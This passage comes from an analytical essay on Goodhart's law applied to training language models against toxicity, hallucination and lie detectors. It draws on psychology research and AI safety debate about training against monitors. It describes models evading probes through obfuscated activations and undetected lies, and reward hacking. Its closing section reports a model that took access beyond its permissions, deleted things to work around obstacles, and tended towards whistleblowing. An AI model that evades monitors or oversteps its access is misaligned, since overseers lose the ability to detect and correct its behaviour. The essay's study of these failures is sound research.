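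| Wong and colleagues | Basic probe or judge penalty | Most runs cheat | Yes, if the errors are systematic |
| Wong and colleagues | Probe fitted to the loophole, new runs | Cheating suppressed, activations drift | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Strong penalty, probe fitted to the model's own attempts | 1–5% of passing solutions cheat, probe stays accurate | No, the slogan suggests the opposite |

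## Whether the category of adversarial Goodhart would have helped

*Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), a blog post, went beyond Strathern's slogan by splitting Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant turned it into a short paper a year later. One mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, occurs when an agent with different goals breaks the link between proxy and goal. This seems to describe a model learning to get its lies past a probe, and the paper came out before any of the experiments in the last three sections. A researcher who knew the category might have predicted evasion where someone who knew only the slogan did not.

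### The four categories

Manheim and Garrabrant call whoever chooses the proxy the regulator. The regulator wants a high value of a goal G but can observe only a metric M, so it allows only states of the world in which M exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse. In training against a detector, the regulator is the developer, the states are possible outputs, and M is high when the detector flags nothing.

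In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M differs from the goal G only by noise, M = G + normal(μ, σ²). Garrabrant gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but the best player is only 6 ft 3 in and a random seven-footer would probably not be as good. He advises choosing the option with the highest score, since it is still the best bet, and using a proxy that correlates better with the goal if there is one. To find out how good the result is, he suggests a second proxy whose errors are independent of those of the first. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they set aside data for testing.

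In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to a region where the old relationship between the metric M and the goal G no longer holds. The regulator may have fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, and the terms it left out become large in unusual ones. Or the relationship may change, for example from G = M + x below some value of M to G = M + y above it. This happens with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Garrabrant recommends regularisation, such as a KL penalty, or quantilisation, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the very best.

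Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator's own action changes the relationship between metric and goal. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' test scores raises M without teaching them anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and they describe two related cases, in which the regulator acts on a shared cause of the metric and the goal or on a link between them. Garrabrant suggests either choosing among existing options by their scores, which leaves the causes unchanged, or checking that the proxy causes the goal. Manheim is more pessimistic about the second remedy in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), because working out causes is hard even with randomised trials.

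Adversarial Goodhart requires another party, such as a young basketball player who lies about his height because he knows that teams select on it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the category in two. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts with the regulator's later selection in mind. Their model is

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

where R stands for the regulator, A for the agent, and X for something that raises the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. The agent favours states with a high M_A. If X is negative as often as positive, this does nothing for the agent's goal at first, because a high product can come from two negative numbers as easily as from two positive ones. Then the regulator selects for a high M_R, and so for a high X, and among the states that remain a high M_A goes with a high G_A. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine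 Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the energy company Enron as a real case. Electricity grids set prices by a known optimisation rule, so an owner of power plants can plan maintenance in a way that moves prices in its favour.

The other half of the category is the cobra effect, named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. Here the regulator gives the agent a reason to care about the metric:

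new G_A = old G_A + M_R

In the normal version, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects for a high M_R, which worsens the noise problem or pushes the metric into an extreme region.

Garrabrant admits that people understand very little about how to avoid adversarial Goodhart. If the adversary is not superintelligent, he suggests keeping the proxy secret, as an employer might by not telling staff how it evaluates them. His only other idea, which he says is not a good plan, is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no influence on the outcome.

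### Two detectors, sorted by category

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) contains a clean toxicity case. The researchers trained a language model with a reward of 1 minus Perspective's score. They point out that Perspective had learned from comments on online platforms, and not from anything their model wrote. For hallucinations, a good case is the set of probes that Prasad and colleagues used to grade a model's corrections of its own false claims. Neither paper sorts its reward by the four categories, but a reader who did so might arrive at these predictions and checks:

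| Category | Toxicity reward | Hallucination reward | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Toxicity falls less than the score suggests | Corrections are right less often than the probe estimates | A second judge with independent errors |
| Extremal | The model writes text unlike online comments, where a low score means little | Corrections become unlike those the probe learned from | Outside grading, repeated as the model moves away from its start |
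| Causal | The model drops the words that raise the score but stays hostile | The model's activations change while its text stays the same | A search for ways to move the score without moving the goal |
| Adversarial | The model finds insults that Perspective misses | The model finds false corrections that the probe accepts | A detector that plays no part in training |

The checks are sensible, but the rows overlap. Suppose the toxicity model starts to write veiled insults. Perspective missed many of those before training too, so one reader might say that training selected for existing errors and call the case regressional. Another might call it extremal, because such insults are now far more common than in the comments Perspective learned from. A third might call it causal, because hostility leads to slurs, slurs lead to a high score, and training removed the link in between. Anyone who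 sees the model as an agent with an incentive to score well will call it adversarial. Each reader can defend their answer from the definitions.

With the hallucination probes, the choice of label affects which remedy a reader looks for. If the model's activations shift until a probe no longer reacts, a reader who calls this causal will try to close the route by which the score can move on its own, as Prasad and colleagues did with a frozen copy of the model. A reader who calls it adversarial will find secrecy recommended, but a detector can't stay secret while it supplies the reward, because its verdicts are the training signal.

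Prasad and colleagues seem to have reached their precaution more directly. They cite 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues on obfuscated activations for the claim that models learn to evade monitors. They thought their reward probes might do worse on the trained model's activations, but that the probes that flag claims would probably be fine, because training never optimised for or against those. Both expectations were about particular probes and could have turned out to be wrong.

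Two of the sources suggest opposite precautions against extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant trace extremal effects in machine learning to limited data and overly simple models. Prasad and colleagues worry that overly flexible reward models can fit limited data in many ways and then generalise badly, which is partly why they chose very simple probes. Both could be right, but a developer who has labelled a problem "extremal" still doesn't know whether to make the detector larger or smaller.

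The check in the regressional row has been common practice in toxicity research. *Let the Models Respond* (2023) used a hate-speech classifier from Facebook as the reward for two chat models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and measured the result with Perspective. How useful such a check is depends on Garrabrant's condition that the errors be independent. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of toxic texts. If the misses are independent, the second detector catches 90% of what gets past the first, but if both miss the same texts, it catches none of it. Faal and Schmitt's two classifiers used near-identical definitions of toxicity, so they were probably closer to the second case.

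How training uses a detector's output also affects evasion, but the table has no row for it. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* also describes a version in which each sentence earned a reward equal to the amount by which it lowered Perspective's score for the text so far. These rewards add up to the whole-answer reward, apart from a constant, so the proxy and the predictions from all four categories are the same. Yet the paper reports lower toxicity after fewer training steps with the sentence rewards. More precise feedback helps a model find whatever raises the reward, which can include gaps in the detector. In Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments, models trained with the same kind of labels ended up either mostly honest or lying nearly all the time, depending on how training used the labels.

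### Disagreements among specialists

Even people who know the taxonomy well classify the same thing differently. Gao and colleagues applied the four categories to their scaling experiment and used answer length to illustrate two of them. They called it extremal when a proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping, and causal when informative answers merely tend to be long, so that selecting for length gives longer answers that are no more informative. They expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. But Garrabrant had written that causal Goodhart goes away when one only selects outputs with a high score. Best-of-n does only that, so by his definition the half of their experiments that used it could not have shown causal Goodhart.

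*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply on the same forum, disputes that regressional Goodhart is an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. The reply also argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful, and that it is defined by agents while the other categories are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the four don't overlap. By the time of writing, the critic had come to accept that the category was worth having, but still wanted to subdivide it. Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had said explicitly that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work.

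Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* sorts failures by whether the decision-maker was wrong about which things cause which, the form of the relationship, or the distribution of chance events. In this scheme, regressional Goodhart occurs when an action affects the measure directly, bypassing the target, and is not a mistake about chance, despite the "noise" in its definition. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably call this metric manipulation and classify it as causal Goodhart. In Mateusz's scheme, adversarial Goodhart is a special case of the world having changed between learning and acting.

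A 2019 attempt to match the four categories to another classification of AI failures put reward tampering under causal Goodhart. The adversarial type had no definite place, because an adversary can exploit any difference between proxy and goal. A blogger who tried to classify an everyday case, in which people agree with you because you have power over them, called it adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again.

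*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposes sorting the published lists of AI failures into the four categories as an easy test. If two people sorted them separately, the share of cases they agreed on would show how far the labels can be trusted.

### An adversary without intentions

The most serious objection to the adversarial category is that it directs attention to the model's motives. Gao and colleagues wrote that adversarial Goodhart "occurs when the policy actively manipulates the proxy". They left it for future work because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models became capable of such strategies.

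They added the word "actively," though it's a natural thing to read into a definition that mentions an agent with different goals. A developer who asks whether a small chatbot is actively manipulating a toxicity classifier will answer no, and may then stop thinking about evasion, even though evasion doesn't require a motive. The invented example of veiled insults involved none. There is also no need to suppose that the Llama model planned anything when it learned to write the kinds of lies Cundy and Gleave's probe missed. It had 8 billion parameters, not many more than the 6 billion of the larger of the two policies in the scaling experiment.

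Gao and colleagues did notice the failure, a drop in their gold score, and they expected extremal Goodhart to be the main reason. That classification is defensible, and perhaps better than the alternative. But readers who take away only that adversarial effects belong to stronger models may wrongly assume that evasion does too.

Manheim and Garrabrant allowed a less psychological reading. A footnote in their paper counts evolution as a form of selection pressure, because each generation starts from the states that survived the last one. Reinforcement learning works similarly. Manheim later wrote that failures involving several agents need no malice, and in his answer to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* he described all such failures as single-agent failures with a different trigger. On this view, an adversary is one more cause of the same kinds of metric failure that occur without one.

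The non-causal cobra effect, read in this way, fits a trained policy closely. Taking logarithms of the e^(r/β) rule for the ideal end point of training, with r the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty, gives

log(new probability) = log(old probability) + r/β − constant

This has the same form as the cobra equation, in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The model's existing habits correspond to the old goal, and the detector's reward to the metric. The equation holds whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention.

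It also suggests looking, before training, for habits that already score well without serving the goal, such as the 10% of veiled insults in the invented example. A developer could sample a few hundred answers from the untrained model, have people mark the toxic ones, and count how many of these the detector passes. This would miss habits too rare to appear in the sample, and strong optimisation can still amplify those. Manheim and Garrabrant don't propose this count, but it follows from their model in a couple of steps.

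Extremal Goodhart does not require an adversary, and it covers the main technical worry about detectors, that they fail on text unlike their training data. Faal and Schmitt gave this worry as a reason for their KL penalty. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* advises against ever optimising a fixed metric without constraint, and recommends external checks before optimising far, especially beyond the data. Hugging Face's detoxification tutorial apparently used one classifier for both reward and testing, so it would not have met this standard.

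Distinguishing the categories can even lead to a calculation. Gao and colleagues considered what happens if developers retrain the reward model on fresh labels several times during a run. In their reinforcement-learning formula for the gain at distance d, d(α − β log d), they attributed the regressional effect to the fitted constant α and most of the extremal effect to the fitted constant β. If a developer splits the run into k rounds, each covering d/k, and the gains add up, the total is

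d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh labels therefore add β · d · log k, which is about 1.4βd with four rounds and twice that with sixteen. The α term stays the same, so retraining helps against failures outside the training data but not against noise. The result assumes that the constants don't change between rounds, and it can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. Someone who thought of Goodhart's law as a single effect would have had no reason to expect fresh labels to help with one part of it and not another.

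### Categories, readers and procedure

The adversarial category probably would not have helped much. Its name leads readers to ask about intentions, its main remedy fails when the detector is used as a reward, and specialists disagree about what belongs in it. The extremal category would have helped more. For regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant recommended a second proxy, which is close to what later researchers call a held-out detector.

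Some of the fault lies with how people have read the taxonomy. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) cites Manheim and Garrabrant, but only to support the familiar statement that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Someone who follows such a citation to the 2018 paper will find the four categories and their models, but not the remedies (the second proxy, quantilisation and secrecy), which are in the 2017 blog post. Manheim and Garrabrant hoped their categories would help explain failures, and a paper written for that purpose doesn't have to say who should check which outputs, and when.

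The lack of such a procedure seems to me the larger fault, because better categories would not have made up for it. Faal and Schmitt had the extremal idea and a second classifier, but they still had no human raters. The table of predictions above contains four reasonable checks, but a developer could fill it in, agree with every row and start the training run without changing it. The table also has no row for over-suppression. If the developer defines the goal as low toxicity, a model that stops writing about gay people does not count as a Goodhart effect, since the metric and the goal have improved together.

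### Sorting by outcome

Other schemes classify behaviour by its outcome and leave the mechanism open. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, such as a student copying homework to get a good mark. The definition applies equally to a scheming model and to one that stumbled on a loophole. *The Obfuscation Atlas* similarly sorts the results of training against a probe by whether the model ends up honest or evades detection through its activations or its text.

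Majka and El-Mhamdi give the most exact version. They let the selection threshold on the proxy rise without limit and record what happens to the goal, and in two of the four cases also whether the proxy still correlates with it:

| Outcome | Correlation among the top-scoring outputs | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Reaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Reaches its maximum |
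| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The benign case has no counterpart among the four mechanisms, and it is useful for describing detectors. DeepMind's 2021 interventions reduced toxicity, and most of what Perspective still flagged afterward was a false alarm. This resembles the benign outcome, although real experiments stop long before the limit in the definition. Majka and El-Mhamdi also restrict their analysis to settings without an adversary, so a policy that learns where a detector errs may fall outside their theorems, but the outcome labels would still apply to it.

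Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Of the two invented runs with a fabrication detector, only the one in which fabrication increased meets that definition. Mixed results are harder to classify. If insults become rarer overall but veiled ones become more common, the true objective has improved on average, and a reader has to decide whether to judge by the average.

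Nobody can assign an outcome label before a run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start one. Assigning it afterwards requires an independent measure of the goal, so Wehner and Fritz's baseline run must stay unlabelled until people read its responses.

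## Why people who know a principle often do not apply it

Faal and Schmitt cited two papers on the weaknesses of toxicity classifiers, then relied on one to judge their own model. They may not have connected what they had read with their own experiment. They may also have found a better check too expensive, or had little to gain from one. No study seems to have measured how much each of these causes matters among AI researchers. The available evidence comes from students, management consultants and the history of psychology.

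### The fortress and the tumour

Psychologists use the word "transfer" for applying old knowledge to a new problem. *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied it with a puzzle about a patient whose stomach tumour is inoperable. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that their combined strength destroys it without harming the tissue around it. Only 8% of students thought of this unaided.

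Other students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, so he splits his army into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. Of the students whose instructions included a hint that the story might help, 76% found at least part of the ray solution.

In a later experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what they thought was a memory test. After a short break, they tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 students given a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%). Of the 15 given no hint, three solved it (20%), and two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the fortress story similarly well, at about 32 and 34 of its 43 statements.

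Leaving out the irrelevant stories may have helped a little. In the last experiment, 43% of students found the solution before any hint, but the improvement over 20% could be due to chance. By the end, 76% had found it. Students who had started on the tumour problem before reading the story were no more likely to use the story.

The groups were small, and Gick and Holyoak advised caution because they had used only one target problem. At least one later study, Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the effect of the hint.

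A researcher who can recite Goodhart's law is in much the same position as the students without a hint. The researcher remembers the law, but nothing in a training script indicates that it applies. This account doesn't fit everyone who trained against a detector, however, since Wehner and Fritz cited the law in their abstract and built their experiment around it.

Noticing a vague likeness between two problems is also not enough to solve the second. One student read a version of the story in which the general learns of an unguarded road, and concluded only that the doctor would need new information too. Another student received no hint but said the fortress story was very helpful. This student wrote that it showed "a unique way to attack a problem" but didn't find the solution. Being told that a classifier is an imperfect proxy is about as little help to someone designing a training run.

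### Why stating the principle is not enough

*Schema induction and analogical transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) found that adding a statement or diagram of the principle to a single story did little to help students solve a new problem. When students read two analogous stories and described what they had in common, many worked out the principle themselves, and the same statements and diagrams then helped a lot. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that students who described the principle better were more likely to solve the new problem, with or without a hint.

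Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2004), in *Analogical Encoding*, found a similar pattern among management consultants with a professional interest in learning. They taught 124 consultants about contingent contracts, in which the terms depend on a future event. For instance, a buyer and a seller who disagree about next year's sales can tie the price to the actual sales figure. Every consultant read two examples. Half compared them, and the other half described each one separately. They then negotiated in pairs over a different case in which a contingent contract was the best solution. Of the pairs who had compared the examples, 59% agreed on such a contract, compared with 33% of the other pairs.

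In a second experiment, 106 business students read one example and an explicit statement of the principle, on consecutive pages. When they had to compare the two, 44% of pairs used the principle in the negotiation, but only 19% did when they considered each separately. Almost none of the students who considered them separately noticed that the example illustrated the principle. About 77% of these students also gave general advice, such as having a good relationship with the other side, against 31% of the students who compared.

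Both differences were only just statistically significant, and in the second experiment most of the pairs who had compared still failed to use the principle. The results for separate study are more relevant here, because most researchers read Goodhart's law as a sentence in one place and see a failed experiment in another, if they see the experiment at all. *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, by Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner, reports that teams of negotiators who studied two cases separately did no better than teams with no training.

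These findings may not apply as well to AI researchers, because they are experts. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, cite evidence that transfer fails less severely among experts than among novices. Goodhart's law also has a name, and Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, writes that people are especially likely to retain a shared structure if it has a label. However, the label helps people who have already compared cases and seen what they share, and it's less clear whether it helps those who have learned only the label and the slogan.

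Even experienced people can fail to recall relevant examples. The consultants had about 15 years of work experience on average, and their own firm used a kind of contingent contract, with a low basic fee plus a bonus that depended on results. When the trainers asked for an example of a contingent contract from experience, over half the consultants failed to recall one.

### A league table and a training loop

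Strathern's version of the law came from examinations, and school league tables are a common illustration of it. At first glance, both look almost nothing like a training loop.

| | School league table | Toxicity classifier as a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Well-educated pupils | Text that people don't find toxic |
| Measure | Examination results | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| What adapts | Teachers and head teachers | The numbers inside a model |
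| How it adapts | People work out what raises the results | An algorithm reinforces high-scoring answers |
| What the measure misses | Whatever the examination leaves out | Veiled insults |
| Time needed | Years | Hours or days |

The differences in the rows for what adapts and how it adapts are probably the main reason people miss the similarity between the two cases. Gaming a league table looks like the work of people who know the rules and bend them. A training loop contains no such people, so someone who remembers the league table example for the people in it will find nothing in the loop to remind them of it. The terms also differ, since a school has a target while a model has a reward or a loss. The classifier comes with an accuracy figure that makes it look like a tested instrument, so an engineer may think of it as similar to a thermometer rather than an exam.

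The two share a sequence of relations. A measure follows a goal in ordinary cases but misses part of it. Something then selects for high scores regardless of how they came about, and the cases that the measure misses become more common. According to Gentner and colleagues' 2009 paper, people are worst at retrieving this kind of structure from memory, because they are mostly reminded of earlier cases by similar characters and settings.

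In laboratory studies, people tend to retrieve superficial matches more often than distant analogies. Researchers dispute how far this holds outside the laboratory, where some studies of how people naturally use analogies found the opposite. *A new experimental paradigm for an old problem* combined the two approaches and found that people retrieved superficial matches much more often than distant analogies.

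People can also carry over the wrong part of an analogy. In one of the 1980 experiments, students devised their own plans for the general, and many proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. These students were three times as likely as the rest to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which can't work because the tumour and the healthy tissue still receive the same dose. Similarly, someone who remembers the league table example as a story about a dishonest head teacher may look only for dishonesty in the model and miss evasion that isn't dishonest.

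Surface differences can't explain every case. Faal and Schmitt needed no analogy with schools, because the two papers they cited were about toxicity classifiers and language models. But they may have cited those results without connecting them to their own evaluation. The business students missed the connection even when the principle and the example were on facing or consecutive pages.

### Knowing about a bias

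People also make errors they have learned to recognise. In the short video *Cognitive Biases*, Yale psychologist Laurie Santos describes the G.I. Joe fallacy, her term for the belief that knowing about a bias is enough to overcome it. The name comes from a children's cartoon that told viewers that knowing is half the battle. The blog post *The Cognitive Bias Paradox* quotes a more careful version from a paper by Ariella Kristal and Santos: "Knowing about one's biases does not always allow one to overcome those biases".

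Some errors persist even when a person knows about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has measured them. The remedy is to use the ruler and ignore the impression. Other errors disappear once a person remembers the right warning at the right time, so a reminder can be enough.

Goodhart's law isn't a bias, but evasion resembles the illusion in that knowing about it doesn't stop it. The training algorithm reinforces a veiled insult just as strongly when the researcher knows the law. That knowledge can reduce evasion only if it leads the researcher to change the reward, the strength of the optimisation or the check. A timely reminder might help when researchers judge the result, because those who hope the method worked may accept a falling score too readily.

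### The price of a true label

A researcher may notice the risk, correctly predict evasion and still decide that a check would take too many resources. The reasoning behind that decision starts with the reason for using a detector.

A hypothetical training run with 1,000 rounds of 256 answers each needs 256,000 judgements. Chen and colleagues quoted about $4 per answer for human fact-checking, so true labels for the whole run would cost just over $1 million. A detector that costs a tenth of a cent per answer could judge the same answers for $256. Prasad and colleagues' probes offered a similar but less extreme saving. If true labels had been cheap, the developer would have used them as the reward instead of a detector that the model could learn to evade.

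An independent measure needs the same true labels. Suppose the developer wants to be reasonably sure that under 1% of the unflagged answers contain a fabrication. If people check n answers and find none, the chance of such a clean result when the true rate is 1% is

0.99^n

which falls below 5% at about n = 300. The check therefore costs at least $1,200. Compared with the million dollars that the detector saved, this is very little, about 0.1%. Compared with the $256 that the developer expected to spend on judging answers, it is nearly five times as much. People tend to compare a new expense with the budget they have, and the detector has made that budget small.

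One check may not be enough, because evasion can begin at any point and depends on the settings. Checking ten stages of a run, for four settings and three random seeds, takes 36,000 labels and costs $144,000. Detecting small differences is also expensive. In Wehner and Fritz's experiment, 11% of responses were toxic in one condition and 14% in another. They had 100 responses per condition, but a researcher would need about 1,900 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

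Whether the developer pays also depends on who bears the loss. Let q be the chance that a check finds evasion, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the price of a label. The check is worth its price if

q · L > n · c

If q is 10% and the developer would lose $5,000, perhaps because work has to be repeated, the left side is $500, which is less than the $1,200 cost of the check. If undetected fabrications would cost the model's users $100,000, the left side is $10,000 and the check is worth buying. Both calculations use the same estimate of the danger, so a developer who understands Goodhart's law perfectly could still skip the check by counting only its own loss.

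This explanation fits the work on hallucinations fairly well, since Chen and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both gave cost as their reason for not using human judges. It fits the work on toxicity less well. Welbl and colleagues collected about 900 ratings per setting, which would take about seven and a half hours at half a minute each. Later groups could have run a smaller version, and Faal and Schmitt or Villate-Castillo and colleagues would have learned something from human ratings of even a hundred texts.

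A developer who can't afford enough checks to rule out a rare failure can still afford to look for a common one. At $4 each, the twenty checks that would usually tell the two invented fabrication runs apart cost $80.

### Decades of warnings about statistical power

When people skip a check that takes little effort, the reason may be habit and what their field rewards. Psychology has an unusually well-documented example. The power of a study is its chance of producing a statistically significant result if the effect being studied is real. It depends largely on the number of participants, and researchers can calculate it before they begin.

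In 1962 Jacob Cohen calculated the statistical power of the studies in one volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. The median power to detect a medium-sized effect was 0.46, so a typical study was slightly more likely to miss such an effect than to find it. Cohen's paper became famous, and textbooks and courses began to cover power.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do Studies of Statistical Power Have an Effect on the Power of Studies?*, repeated the exercise for the successor journal's 1984 volume. Median power was 0.37. They attributed the decline to the stricter significance thresholds that researchers had begun to use when running many tests at once. Researchers mentioned power in only two of 64 experiments and estimated it in none. When they hoped to find no effect, they usually took a non-significant result as confirmation, although median power in those cases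 was 0.25.

People can easily mistake a low score from an evaded detector for evidence that nothing is wrong, just as they can mistake a non-significant result from a tiny study for evidence of no effect. Both are weak evidence.

Psychologists could be running studies with low power out of ignorance, or because small studies can produce more significant results. Suppose a psychologist can recruit 256 participants and is studying real effects of medium size. Two studies with 128 participants each have a power of about 0.8, so they give 1.6 significant results on average. Four studies with 64 participants each have a power of only about 0.5, but they give 2.0 on average. Someone whose career depends on significant results does better with the four smaller studies, which also offer twice as many chances of a false positive.

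Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, argued that such incentives can preserve poor methods without anyone intending it. They gathered surveys of statistical power from six decades of behavioural science and found that average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement over that period. They also simulated a community of laboratories that differed in how much effort they put into each study. Laboratories that put in less effort ran more studies and produced more false positives. New laboratories copied the methods of those that had published most, so effort declined over the generations and false findings increased. Replication slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the simulation, copying and a reward for output were enough to produce this result, though real laboratories may have had other reasons for using poor methods.

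Two later surveys make the history less bleak. Rossi (1990), in *Statistical Power of Psychological Research*, found an average power of 0.57 for medium effects in three journals from 1982, so whether power rose or fell after 1960, and by how much, depends on which studies one counts. Fraley, Chong and colleagues (2022), in *Journal N-Pact Factors From 2011 to 2019*, found that sample sizes in social and personality psychology had grown considerably. By 2019, the typical study in eight of the nine journals had a power of at least 0.8 to detect a correlation of 0.2. Sample sizes grew while psychologists were reforming how they published and judged research, after half a century in which warnings alone had achieved little.

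Some of the same conditions exist in training against detectors. Tutorials such as Hugging Face's give newcomers a design to copy. When a new paper uses a standard set of prompts and scores the outputs with Perspective, readers can compare its results with older ones. Human ratings take longer to collect and don't fit into existing tables of results. They can also make a striking improvement look smaller, whereas a larger sample gives a psychologist a better chance of a publishable result. The incentive to skip human ratings may therefore be stronger than the incentive psychologists had to keep samples small. But nobody has shown that detector papers without independent measures do better in peer review or attract more imitators, so the comparison is plausible but unproven.

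### How much of the gap is hindsight

All three explanations assume that people failed to apply a principle they knew. Hindsight may exaggerate that failure, because a result that seems obvious now may not have been obvious before the training run.

Simply Psychology's *cognitive bias* credits Baruch Fischhoff with first documenting hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. People who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Others were told that the British had won and then asked how likely this had been, based on the passage; their average was about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but the knowledge still influenced them.

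Memory shifts in the same way. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember them as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened. AI researchers asked today what they expected from an experiment in 2022 would be prone to the same error.

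Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probes still worked after preference training against them. Readers can explain this by pointing out that the training used answers scored in advance. But if the probes had failed, many readers would have said that this was predictable from Goodhart's law, so hindsight can make either result seem obvious. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the true reward ended below an earlier peak only about a fifth of the time. A researcher who started a run without expecting disaster therefore wasn't necessarily ignoring Goodhart's law.

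Papers are poor evidence of what their authors expected. Authors write most of the text after seeing the results, and they may leave out a risk because everyone in the field knows it, because space is short, or because it never came up. A warning is ambiguous too. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues wrote that a model might learn to outperform their classifiers, they may have had this risk in mind from the start, or a reviewer may have asked for a paragraph on limitations.

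The published record also leaves out teams that expected evasion and therefore decided not to train against their detectors, because they have no result to publish. The developers Cundy and Gleave mention, who keep lie detectors out of training, are an example. Counting published experiments therefore overstates how often researchers who knew the principle failed to apply it, and nobody can tell from the papers by how much.

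Hindsight can't explain everything, however. Being unsure whether evasion will happen is enough reason for a research group to include an independent measure. Even if Faal and Schmitt reasonably expected their method to work, they could have learned whether it had from a few hundred human ratings.

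## Specific rules, recorded predictions and other ways to change an experiment

Goodhart's law doesn't specify an action, so nobody can check whether a researcher has "applied" it. In recent years AI safety researchers have promoted a narrower rule that does, and companies have adopted it, broken it by accident and reported the breaches. Medicine and psychology have instead tried making researchers write down their predictions and measures before seeing any results.

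### The most forbidden technique

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. In item 27, which also appears in MIRI's 2025 edited version, *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. This is more specific than Strathern's sentence because it describes the failure, but he did not estimate how much of each effect to expect.

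*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a long survey of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky and a 2025 version of his point by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In Mowshowitz's version, a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers use a technique T to analyse M. His rule is to train only on X, never on M or T, because T is how developers find out whether a model is misbehaving. He calls training on T "the Most Forbidden Technique".

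A developer can follow this rule without forecasting anything, and a colleague can read the code to check whether the probe's score goes into the reward.

However, the rule is poorly suited to guarding against Goodhart's law in general. A toxicity classifier uses only the model's output, so the rule allows Faal and Schmitt's design, in which one classifier supplied the reward and a similar one evaluated the result. Yet it forbids the hallucination probes of Prasad and colleagues, which worked reasonably well. The rule protects a developer's ability to monitor the model and has little to do with whether the training achieves its goal.

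### One company's version

In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, with a section on what it calls "Goodharting". Anthropic says there that, with two exceptions, it does not train against monitors that read a model's written reasoning or activations. It says it also does not train directly against its alignment audits or the monitors it runs during training and deployment.

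Anthropic does act on what the monitors find, which could also make them less reliable, though more slowly. To limit this, it separates its data into three parts. The monitors and audits serve as a test set. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source that resembles neither the test set nor the evaluation.

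During early use inside the company, the model sometimes took more access than it should have or deleted things to work around an obstacle. Anthropic added training environments that penalise such behaviour. It predicted that rewarding the model for finishing the task in these environments could teach it to do the same things more covertly, so it left that reward out. Anthropic did not try to fix some other problems this way, such as the model's tendency towards whistleblowing, because it had not yet studied their causes well enough.

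### Breaches by accident

One of the two exceptions was a technical error that gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. All of these episodes involved computer use, office tasks or a small set of science and engineering problems. Anthropic does not know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

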